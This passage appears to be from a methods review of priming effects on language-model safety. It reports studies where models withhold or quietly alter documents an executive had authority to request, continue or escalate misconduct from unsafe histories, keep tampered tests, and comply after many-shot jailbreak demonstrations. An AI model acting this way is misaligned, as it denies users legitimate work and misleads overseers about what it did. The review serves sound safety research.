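In *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*, Branigan and Pickering (2017) argue that structural priming can show how people represent sentences in the mind, partly because the two forms describe the same event, so meaning alone cannot explain why a speaker repeats one of them. They add that a priming effect is much harder to link to a particular representation when the conditions differ in both meaning and syntax. Mahowald and colleagues likewise limited their meta-analysis to alternatives with nearly the same meaning. "I restarted the belt" and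 "I will wait for the inspector" have different meanings and consequences, so on this view a shift between them is weak evidence about any shared structure.

Some priming experiments use alternatives that differ in meaning. *Shared and distinct mechanisms in deriving linguistic enrichment* (Bott and Chemla, 2016) studied sentences such as "Some of the symbols are diamonds", which can mean "some and possibly all" (the weaker reading) or "some but not all" (the stronger reading). Participants first matched sentences to pictures that forced one of the two readings. They then saw a new sentence with a picture that fitted only the weaker reading, and could accept it or ask for a better picture. The 187 participants included in the analysis chose the stronger reading more often after primes that had forced it.

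Priming does not require two forms with the same meaning, but the effect was much larger when prime and target used the same kind of expression, such as "some" followed by "some". The regression coefficient was 0.99 when the expressions matched and 0.13 when they differed, as with "some" followed by "four". A safety experiment whose primes and targets share no topics or words relies on transfer between dissimilar cases, which was the weaker effect here. Later experiments on how people interpret such expressions added neutral baselines and found robust priming only towards readings that people did not normally expect.

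*Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test six language models, with written descriptions instead of pictures. "Fewer than three circles are red" is literally true if no circles are red, though people tend to overlook that case. Some primes forced the model to accept such an empty case and others did not. A baseline used unrelated trials, three fillers separated each prime and target from the previous pair, and the answer options appeared in random order. The results suggested that most of the models do not share the human tendency to overlook the empty case. The study also shows that a nearly complete priming design can work for language models when the possible answers differ in meaning.

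None of this fully answers the objection. Bott and Chemla's participants had no reason to prefer either reading, while developers train chat models to prefer refusal in many situations. The two replies also differ in content, tone and consequences, and any of these differences could cause the effect.

Even if the objection holds, a reliable difference in unsafe answers must come from the difference between the primes, because the experimenter wrote both and kept everything else the same. But the result would not show that the model has an abstract representation of "skipping a check" that the prime and target share. Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017), in *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?*, doubt this kind of conclusion even for grammar, because a priming effect does not by itself identify its source. For safety, the word "structural" is therefore best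 read as an analogy. This limitation matters little to a developer who mainly wants to know whether certain earlier text makes a model less safe.

### Four explanations for a shift

If the assistant restarts the belt more often after prime A, the cause could be priming proper, meaning that earlier behaviour makes similar behaviour more likely without giving the model an instruction, a format to copy or relevant information. The model could also be following an instruction, if the context includes a line such as "keep handling requests this way". It could be copying a format, starting its reply with "I have" and completing the sentence to fit. Or it could be reasonably inferring, for example, that this organisation lets its assistant act before confirmations arrive.

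Several of these can operate at once. The table gives a control for each pair.

| Explanations | Control that separates them |
|---|---|
| Priming and instruction | Run both primes with and without the instruction. Only priming predicts a difference between them when it is absent. |
| Priming and format | Give both primes the same layout and opening words, and use a different layout for the target. Copying predicts that the shift disappears. |
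| Priming and inference | Set the prime in an unrelated organisation and state the target's rules in every condition. Inference predicts that the shift disappears. |
| Instruction and format | Give the instruction without an example, then the example without the instruction. |
| Instruction and inference | Give the order without any supporting fact, then the fact without any order. |
| Format and inference | Keep the facts and change the layout, then keep the layout and make the facts irrelevant. |

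Rodríguez Salgado used part of the first control. Two system prompts differed by one sentence, which required the model to stay consistent with the earlier history. Given an unsafe history, several leading models never chose an unsafe action under the neutral prompt, which lacked that sentence, and nearly always chose one when it was included. With the sentence and an entirely safe history, no model chose unsafe actions more than 8% of the time. The shift in these leading models required both the instruction and an unsafe history, so it is not priming in the strict sense. A full version of the control would also pair a safe history with the neutral prompt. Without that condition, we can't tell whether the history caused the unsafe actions of models that often acted unsafely under the neutral prompt.

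To measure format copying separately from compliance, Dai and Patel added a fixed string to the start of the demonstrated replies and counted how often models copied the string and how often they complied. Some models copied the string even when they refused. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) placed sets of numbers before a question about dinner-party guests, and one apparent effect was that models imitated the examples' format regardless of what the numbers meant. Researchers who counted every change in output as a priming effect would have misinterpreted both results.

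### When context should change the answer

Reasonable inference differs from the other explanations because it can be what a developer wants. If an earlier message contains the inspector's signed approval, the assistant should restart the belt, and a model that showed no shift would be ignoring its instructions and the facts. A context effect is warranted when the earlier text gives a good reason to change the answer, as it does here, and unwarranted when it does not.

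Several studies choose their primes with this distinction in mind. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gives a model a positive, neutral or negative account of someone's past conduct before a decision, and treats any influence from irrelevant conduct as a concern. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) compares positive and negative distractors with a neutral one. But whether a prime is relevant depends on the target. A person's history of lying is relevant to whether to believe them, but not to which of two strangers they should help. Before seeing any results, the experimenter should therefore decide whether each prime ought to change each answer.

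Some tasks have a measure of success that can help show whether an agent is adapting sensibly to its context, though most ethical decisions do not. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same stages and types of action but different stories: a disease outbreak, an IT fault and a theft. Agents favoured different actions depending on the story. If they were adapting sensibly, use of the favoured action should have correlated with success. It did for the IT story, but for each of the other two it correlated with failure in two of the three models. These correlations don't show that the action caused the failures, since struggling agents may have repeated it more often.

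The belt experiment would be more useful with an added prime that contains a valid reason, such as the signed approval. If the model responds to the approval but not the map, it is using context well. If it responds to neither, it may not be using the earlier text at all, and a priming effect of zero would be weak evidence of safety.

### A worked example

Suppose the experimenter has written 200 requests like the one about the conveyor belt. The model answers each request once after prime A and once after prime B. These numbers are invented.

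| | Unsafe after B | Safe after B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe after A | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Safe after A | 6 | 160 | 166 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The unsafe rate is 34/200, or 17%, after prime A and 16/200, or 8%, after prime B. The priming effect is therefore 9 percentage points. As an odds ratio, it is

(34/166) / (16/184) = 2.4

The 170 requests with the same outcome after both primes contribute nothing to the difference. All of it comes from the other 30, of which 24 were unsafe only after A and 6 only after B. If the primes were equivalent, these 30 should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

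(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one as high as 10.8 about once in a thousand.

The pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With *b* requests unsafe only after A, *c* unsafe only after B and *n* requests in all, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √28.38 / 200 = 0.027

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, giving 9 ± 5.2 points. If the analyst treated the answers as coming from two separate sets of requests, the interval would be 9 ± 6.4 points. The paired interval is narrower because some requests are more likely than others to get an unsafe answer after either prime, and comparing each request with itself removes that variation.

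Dividing 24 by 6 gives another odds ratio, 4, which estimates how much prime A multiplies the odds for a given request. The ratio of 2.4 compares the overall rates. The two differ because requests have different starting odds, and averaging over the requests pulls the overall ratio towards 1.

A neutral baseline would show how much each prime changed the rate of unsafe answers. If 18 of the 200 answers were unsafe after the neutral library exchange, the baseline rate would be 9%. Prime A would then have raised the rate by 8 percentage points, and prime B would have lowered it by only 1.

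### Items and repeated samples

A language model can answer the same request thousands of times, so it is easy to produce an enormous dataset from very few requests. More samples give a better estimate of how the model treats those requests, but they reveal nothing about others. If the true priming effect varies between requests with variance σ², and sampling adds variance τ² to the difference measured from one pair of answers, then the variance of the average over *n* requests with *m* pairs of answers each is

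σ²/*n* + τ²/(*nm*)

Increasing *m* reduces only the second term. When the experimenter computes log-odds directly from probabilities, τ² is essentially zero, so repeating the run doesn't make the estimate more precise.

Meincke and colleagues' main study covered three models, six target substances, seven persuasion techniques and two versions of each prompt, with 500 conversations per combination, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. If all of the conversations were independent, the margin of error would be about half a point, but they cover only six substances. If the effect had a standard deviation of 20 points between substances, a figure assumed here for illustration, the margin of error for the average effect across substances in general would be about 21 points. With 200 substances it would be under 3. The direction of the result is still well supported,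 since compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique.

The same problem applies to the primes. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects varied considerably with the wording of each technique, so one pair of prompts cannot separate the effect of a technique from the effect of its wording. Sinclair and colleagues' use of ten primes per target is a good model. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a study of repetition priming, checks for this sensitivity with three prompt templates with the same meaning.

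The analysis should then reflect what the experimenter sampled. Armstrong's 3,600 question pairs cover only 120 topics (activities, foods, animals and social groups), so Armstrong computed confidence intervals by resampling the topics rather than the individual pairs. Another option is a mixed-effects regression, which lets requests differ in their starting rates and in how much a prime changes those rates. Tanaka and colleagues used one with terms for both items and random seeds. They treated each of 80 seeds as a participant, although 80 runs of one model provide evidence only about that model.

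### How close existing studies come

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have applied the complete design to safety-relevant behaviour, though several studies have many of its features. That design includes matched primes, a neutral baseline, a fixed target on a different topic with little shared wording, dose and lag that vary separately, random ordering, and an analysis by item.

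| Study | Primes compared | Topics of prime and target | Dose and lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | "Yes" or "No" as the model's earlier answer | Different questions about the same thing | One answer, just before the target | Log-odds of "Yes" |
| Tanaka and colleagues | Accepting an empty or a non-empty case, plus a baseline | Same task, varied shapes and colours | One prime, just before the target | Choice of picture |
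| Rodríguez Salgado | Safe or unsafe past actions | Same scenario | 0 to 3 unsafe actions | Safe or unsafe action |
| Dai and Patel | Helpful answers to harmful or benign requests | Requests from separate collections | Up to 128 demonstrations in varied orders | Judged compliance |
| Meincke and colleagues | Prompts with or without a persuasion technique | Closely connected | Not varied | Judged compliance |

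The studies by Armstrong and by Tanaka and colleagues have the tightest controls, but neither concerns safety. Among the safety studies, Dai and Patel come closest to this standard in controlling dose and keeping the demonstrations separate from the test requests. However, their harmful and benign demonstrations also differ in subject matter, so they are not strictly matched primes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* has both opposing verdicts and two baselines, but the planted verdict concerns the same moral question as the target, so the study measures whether a model stands by an answer rather than whether its behaviour carries over to new cases.

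Other work shares less of the priming design. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) fixes the opening prompts and the judge, but a model writes every later user turn, so no two conversations differ in just one respect. *Mood Matters* (2026) provides the closest link between grammar and refusal. It reports that internal features tied to the imperative, the form used for commands, affect whether a model refuses. However, it studies the grammar of the request itself, so there is no separate prime. To test whether sentence structure can prime a refusal, an experimenter could place either a harmless command or a harmless question before the same harmful request.

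## Earlier turns and actions as primes

An AI agent on a long task reads a log of the steps so far before it chooses the next one. Another model may have taken some of those steps, and some may have been unsafe. If an unsafe step makes another more likely, one mistake could affect the rest of the task. Researchers have used invented logs to test whether this happens. They have also edited earlier messages in ordinary conversations to see whether the model's final answer changes.

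### Three unsafe actions and one sentence

*History Anchors*, which Rodríguez Salgado published in May 2026, contains 100 short scenarios, ten from each of ten areas such as healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and research integrity. Each scenario lists three unsafe actions as the history so far and asks the model to choose the next action from four options. In two of them, which are safe, the model stops and tells an authority, or pauses and passes the matter to a reviewer. The other two continue the earlier conduct or make it worse. In the scenario about leaked exam material, the model can notify the instructor, ask the integrity office for a ruling, keep using the material, or share the answers.

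Each of 17 models went through every scenario twice, once with the neutral system prompt and once with the added sentence requiring consistency with the history. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model chose an unsafe action.

| Developer | Model | Neutral prompt | With the consistency sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
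| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| | GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 13% | 87% |
| | GPT-4o | 4% | 85% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| | V4 Flash | 37% | 93% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 17% | 92% |
| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 34% | 83% |
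| | Qwen 3.6 Flash | 13% | 55% |

The strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) never chose an unsafe action under the neutral prompt, although they had just read three. With the extra sentence, they chose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time.

The sentence had little effect when all three past actions were safe. For the four strongest models, the results are:

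| | Neutral prompt | With the consistency sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three safe actions | not tested | 7% or less |
| Three unsafe actions | 0% | 91% to 98% |

In statistical terms, the history and the prompt interact, so the effect of each depends on the other. Neither had much effect on these models alone. The meaning of the instruction explains much of this interaction, because an instruction to match the history only calls for unsafe conduct if the history contains some.

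Rodríguez Salgado suggests that safety training teaches models to judge the current request, but that they treat the log as a demonstration of how the agent behaves. However, the four strongest models saw the same demonstration under the neutral prompt and did not follow it. For those models, obedience to the system prompt is a simpler explanation. Adding a prompt that openly tells the model to continue the misconduct could test this. If the models refused that order but obeyed the vaguer sentence, the history would be doing more than filling in the details of an instruction.

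The interaction may also be smaller in log-odds than in percentages. No unsafe choices in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a safe history and a neutral prompt would choose an unsafe action 0.01% of the time. If the unsafe history multiplied the odds by 100, the rate would be 1%, and if the sentence multiplied them by 700, it would be 6.5%. Both together would give 87.5%, with no interaction in log-odds. The study recorded only the chosen options, so its results are equally consistent with this account and with one in which the unsafe history has no effect by itself.

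### Option order and dose

To check for position preferences, Rodríguez Salgado reran five of the models with the options in three other orders. With the consistency sentence, the unsafe rate fell from 98% to 91% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 55% to 50% for Qwen 3.6 Flash, and changed by at most one point for the other three. Under the neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 76% to 47%, so part of its apparent willingness to continue unsafe conduct was a preference for a position in the list. With the reordered options, the consistency sentence raised Gemini's unsafe rate by 53 points, compared with 24 points in the main results.

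The dose test varied how many of the three past actions were unsafe and kept the consistency sentence. A single unsafe action raised the rate from 4% to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to at least 72% for Gemini 3 Flash and both DeepSeek models. Sonnet 4.6 rose to 44% after one unsafe action and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or less after one and rose to 76% after two.

When a history has two safe actions followed by an unsafe one, it is unclear what staying consistent would mean. GPT-5.5 behaved roughly as if it followed the majority, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as if it followed the latest action. However, the unsafe actions always came last, so the effects of dose and lag could not be separated. A history with one unsafe action followed by two safe ones would help separate them.

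The main experiment and the dose test both include the condition with three unsafe actions and the consistency sentence, so comparing them gives an idea of how repeatable the figures are. Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions 91% of the time in one and about 70% in the other. The corresponding figures were 22% and 5% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 83% and at least 95% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. These differences are surprisingly large, because Rodríguez Salgado had set the models to give their most probable answer each time. They are much smaller than the effect of the consistency sentence on the strongest models, but they make finer comparisons between models unreliable.

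### Models at the two extremes

Nine of the 17 models chose unsafe actions in at least 13% of scenarios under the neutral prompt. These results look more like priming in the strict sense, because nothing told the models to continue as before, but the cause is uncertain without a control that pairs a safe history with the neutral prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafe actions in only 4% of scenarios after safe actions, so it could choose the safe options, though the consistency sentence in that condition also favoured them.

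The sentence had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 nano and modest effects on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Rodríguez Salgado argues that larger models are more vulnerable because the ability to extrapolate from a pattern grows with general capability. The smaller models may just have followed the instruction less reliably, which would not make them safer in general. In one scenario, officials who have been holding back early reports of an infection must say whether they have seen a cluster of cases. With the sentence included, every model except GPT-5.4 nano chose an unsafe action.

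The paper also reports that models often escalated the misconduct rather than just continuing it. In a scenario about a student who has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, nine models chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned. Escalation seems to have been less common across the full set of scenarios. Each option had a hidden harm score, from −10 for the safest to +7 for continuing and +10 for escalating. Sonnet 4.6's average of 6.81 means it escalated in at most five of the 100 scenarios, and the same calculation gives a maximum of 24 for Opus 4.7.

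Rodríguez Salgado alone wrote the scenarios and assigned the harm scores. The past actions are one-line summaries rather than real logs, and each model answered each scenario once per condition. Reasoning was off wherever the developer allowed it, so the models had little chance to reconsider. The study did not test any defence, such as a second sentence that puts safety above consistency.

Newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, may behave differently, though not necessarily better. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, the successor to the model with the largest shift, resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall. Anthropic also reports that it is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefilled text, which is an opening that someone else writes for the model's reply.

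### Taking over another model's work

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence on newer models. In its takeover tasks, a stronger model inherits the conversation and files of a weaker model that has already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. To pass, the stronger model has to check the earlier work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. Leading models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves.

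The 16-point gap is not purely a priming effect, because a model that takes over has more to do than one that starts afresh, and can fail by missing a problem as well as by continuing the misconduct. In many cases, the model noticed the cheating and called it wrong but left it in place. When an earlier model had edited the test itself, OpenAI's Astra kept the edited version, while Anthropic's Opus restored the original. In a small follow-up experiment, the new model saw exactly what had changed before it took over. The results were mixed, which suggests that failure to notice was not the whole problem.

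*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four mechanisms that might lead a model to continue an unsafe plan that it would reject as a direct request. In one, the model treats the plan as already approved by a person. In another, it completes the obvious next step without reconsidering the original decision. The paper outlines an experiment with eight histories, which include or omit each of three components and all end with the same instruction to continue. It adds a control with a safe pending action in the same syntax as the unsafe one. If the safe version had the same effect, the cause would be the log's format rather than the unsafe content. The two versions are close to a pair of matched primes, and Rodríguez Salgado's summaries have no equivalent.

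### Replaying a conversation without the model's replies

In ordinary conversations, the earlier text includes the model's own replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether those replies affect the final answer. They measured how well models completed tasks and didn't measure safety, though their method could be used for that too.

Li and colleagues gave five models six kinds of task, including maths problems, code and database queries. Average scores were 0.14 to 0.22 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a user revealed the instructions a piece at a time than when the model received them all at once. To test whether the models' own replies contributed to the drop, they kept the user's messages from the finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

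Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 without the models' earlier replies, an increase of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because earlier drafts contained useful work. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures, although some of these results would probably have changed on any second attempt.

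Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the context, so as a control, Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word until it matched the length of the original reply. On a subset of 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. Length therefore does not seem to explain the benefit, though they matched word counts rather than token counts.

In a second experiment, called Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues changed one of the model's replies at a time. The model then rewrote its later replies, while the user's messages stayed the same. They applied this to 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instructions. At least one edit raised the score in 64% of these conversations. On average, 32% of the edits in a conversation helped, 58% made no difference and 11% did harm.

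These percentages exaggerate the effect of the edits. Conversations that went badly the first time tend to go better on a second attempt even if nothing changes, and each one had about six chances to improve. Li and colleagues checked this by replaying 40 of the conversations with the original reply left in. Editing a reply raised the average score by 0.085 more than an unedited replay did, compared with 0.148 in the main analysis of all 237. This check covered only one model, Qwen3-14B. They also ran 60 of the most influential edits three times, and only 43 had an effect in the same direction each time.

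The distance between the edited reply and the final message had almost no correlation with the size of the effect. Distance mattered much less here than it did for GPT2-large in Sinclair and colleagues' study, where the nearest primes were the strongest.

To use the method for safety, a researcher could start with a conversation that ended in harmful compliance, replace one earlier reply at a time and see which change restores the refusal. This would show which reply mattered in a real conversation, whereas most priming experiments use text written for the purpose. The researcher would need unedited replays for comparison. They would also need some conversations that ended safely, to find out which replies had prevented harm.

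The neutral wording would need more care than it did in Li and colleagues' tasks. "Acknowledged" is neutral after part of a maths problem, but after a harmful request it could look like agreement. The user's messages could also stop making sense, because a person trying to talk a model out of a refusal responds to what it has just written, and the replay keeps that response after the refusal has been replaced.

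### When an earlier fact should change the answer

Turn Surgery edits the model's side of a conversation, while *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) edits the user's side, in cases where the history should affect the model's response. Its benchmark contains 195 everyday conversations with pictures, in which an earlier event makes a later, otherwise innocent request dangerous. For example, a user prepares raw chicken on a board and later asks about cutting tomatoes on it, without saying that the board is clean.

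A more controlled test used 60 of these conversations, each in two versions. One earlier user message kept the danger in one version and removed it in the other. In one pair, a garage had a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle was either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. The final request, the pictures and the assistant's earlier replies were identical in both versions. Four models answered each version three times, and the table gives the share of answers that supported going ahead.

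| Model | Danger present | Danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

The edited fact changed the rates by 64 to 72 percentage points. For GPT-6 Sol the odds ratio is about 27, far larger than any in the human priming literature. A developer should want a large effect here, because a model that gave both drivers the same answer would either send one into the garage roof or stop the other for no reason. Training models to disregard earlier turns could lower the unsafe rate in *History Anchors* but also make them worse at using relevant facts from those turns.

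The models also made mistakes in both dangerous and harmless cases. GPT-6 Sol told users to go ahead in about one dangerous case in six. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most cautious in dangerous cases, but in more than a quarter of the harmless ones it did not simply support the plan. Some of those replies may have been reasonable requests for more information.

In half of the pairs, the assistant's earlier replies were bare acknowledgements, which could not contradict either version of the fact. The shift in those pairs was still 57 to 66 points. A weakness of the test is that Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all the replies, including its own, and could see the earlier messages. In the benchmark's main evaluation, it agreed with human reviewers about safety in 269 of 300 conversations.

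### A user who changes direction

It is harder to decide whether history should count when a user changes their mind without giving a reason. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss a business decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive, who had removed a senior employee called Alex four months earlier, then asked for a document that went against the direction of the discussion.

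Yang used three kinds of history. In the first, the executive stayed convinced that removing Alex was right. In the second, the executive had doubts but kept returning to that view. Both ended with a request for an email offering Alex the job back. In the third, the executive came to see the removal as a mistake, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Yang ran each history 15 times per model and counted how often the model produced a usable document.

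| Model | Convinced, then asks to rehire | Doubtful, then asks to rehire | Regretful, then closes the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| GLM-5 | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 supplied the document in 133 of their 135 runs. As a baseline, Yang gave five of the six models the same requests with no earlier conversation, and they complied all 130 times. The earlier conversation therefore caused the withholding, although none of the requests was harmful.

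The baseline does not show which feature of the history mattered. Yang did not include a control with ten rounds of discussion on an unrelated subject, so some of the effect could come from having any long conversation first. Each model also wrote its own half of the discussion, so the primes differed between models and between runs. The first two columns of the table have the same target, but with only 15 runs each, the difference for Kimi could easily be due to chance. The third column has a different target, so comparing it with the others mixes the effect of the history with the effect of the request itself.

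It is also debatable whether the models were wrong to resist. In 49 of the 73 cases without a document, the model asked the executive to explain or reconsider, and in the other 24 it refused outright. Asking what has changed seems reasonable before a consequential letter goes out, but refusing to write it is harder to defend, since the executive had the authority to decide.

The conversation history also affected the content of the documents, so counting only refusals would have missed much of its effect. Of the 197 documents the models supplied, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested. DeepSeek V4-Pro altered 28 of its 29 rehiring letters, mostly by adding apologies or self-criticism. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out that decision, and another 36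 were emails that announced a pause or delay instead.

Such changes can have consequences. Yang also ran an experiment in which 360 people asked a scripted assistant to write a letter cancelling an investment. One group of 60 received a letter that suspended the investment instead, and 45 of them sent it.

Yang's study and *History Anchors* both tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the results suggest that a model's sensitivity to one kind of history can be a poor guide to its sensitivity to another. GPT-5.5 followed the current instruction in both studies, matching the history when the system prompt required it and supplying every document that the executive requested. Sonnet 4.6 abandoned the unsafe course in all 100 scenarios under the neutral prompt, but kept to the direction of the earlier discussion in 41 of Yang's 45 runs.

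### A refusal as a prime

If models repeated their last type of response, they would be more likely to refuse after a refusal and to help after a helpful answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this with nine models. The title refers to a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for less.

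The target was always a request for one critical opinion, such as which institution of a certain type most deserves a particular accusation. Jordan used 60 such requests and ran each ten times per condition. Some conversations contained only the target. In others, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. In the rest, it first received a larger version of the target that asked it to rank every institution and declare the ranking objectively correct. The models nearly always refused the larger version. The table shows how often four of the nine models answered the target.

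| Model | No earlier turn | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Answering a harmless question made all nine models less likely to answer the target, the opposite of what repetition predicts. Perhaps a factual question sets a tone in which a loaded opinion seems out of place. Jordan did not test a harmless question on an unrelated topic, so the results don't show whether the subject matters.

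The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. The larger request lowered Haiku 4.5's rate by 16 points compared with no earlier turn, but raised it by 13.5 points compared with the harmless question. An experimenter who used only the harmless question as a baseline would have concluded that a refusal made Haiku more likely to help.

Another condition replaced the larger request with one on a different topic, which the models also refused. This raised the answer rate by 17 points for Opus 5 and 11 points for Opus 4.5, but lowered it significantly for five other models. All nine models answered more often after refusing the related request than after refusing the unrelated one. Jordan explains this by proposing that a model stays consistent with its refusal, but only as far as that refusal extends. A model that has declined to give an objective ranking can still offer a hedged opinion without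 contradicting itself.

The 60 requests follow one template, and none asks for harmful help. Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. Jordan also tested borderline prompts from public refusal tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. On these, the larger request did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13 points. The content of the target request mattered more than the earlier turns. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to supply usable content and rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 of them, the model then answered every time, with no earlier turn.

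## Few-shot examples as primes

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that compliance with harmful requests rises, following a power law, as the number of harmful demonstrations grows into the hundreds. This result doesn't show whether the model picks up a response pattern, a decision rule, a character or only a format from the demonstrations. Two studies from 2026 try to separate these possibilities.

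### Three hypotheses about compliance

Dai and Patel tested three hypotheses by mixing *N<sub>h</sub>* demonstrations of helpful answers to harmful requests with *N<sub>b</sub>* demonstrations of helpful answers to harmless ones in the same context.

| Hypothesis | Harmful compliance depends on | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | *N<sub>h</sub>* + *N<sub>b</sub>* | Swapping harmless demonstrations for harmful ones changes nothing |
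| Harmful count | *N<sub>h</sub>* only | Adding harmless demonstrations changes nothing |
| Joint count | *N<sub>h</sub>* and *N<sub>b</sub>* separately | Adding harmless demonstrations raises compliance (amplification) or lowers it (dilution) |

The harmful-count hypothesis rests on the idea that a model already answers harmless requests, so further examples of this tell it nothing new.

The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation. Each context held 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were harmful. The targets were 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets, and each request ran twice with a new random selection of demonstrations. An altered version of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses wrote the demonstrated answers. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply to a target, and any reply other than a refusal counted as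 compliance, even if it was useless.

For Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share and varied significantly with it at every context size, which rules out the total-count hypothesis. The evidence against that hypothesis is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance stayed low throughout. For this model, the harmful share made a significant difference at four of the six context sizes when the harmless demonstrations came from ordinary chats, but at none when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, which are the closest match.

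### What harmless examples do

To choose between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel kept 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations and varied the number of harmless ones. They fitted a regression to the results:

log-odds of compliance = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> log(*N<sub>h</sub>* + 1) + β<sub>2</sub> log(*N<sub>b</sub>* + 1)

If only harmful demonstrations matter, β<sub>2</sub> should be zero. The coefficients look small because they multiply a logarithm rather than a number of demonstrations. Assuming natural logarithms, going from 0 to 32 harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by 33 to the power β<sub>2</sub>, shown in the last column of this table.

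| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β<sub>2</sub> | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

For Llama and Gemma, 32 harmless examples roughly halve the odds of harmful compliance. A rate of 50% would fall to about 35% for Llama and 33% for Gemma. The next 32 would reduce Llama's odds by only another 11%. OLMo's coefficient is indistinguishable from zero, so its results fit the harmful-count hypothesis. GPT-OSS's coefficient is statistically significant but tiny, enough to raise a rate of 10.3% to about 11.4%.

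The harmless demonstrations came before the harmful ones in this test, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the target. Lag therefore cannot explain the dilution. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless demonstrations strengthen the model's picture of itself as a helpful and harmless assistant, even though most are unrelated to safety.

### Demonstrations as evidence

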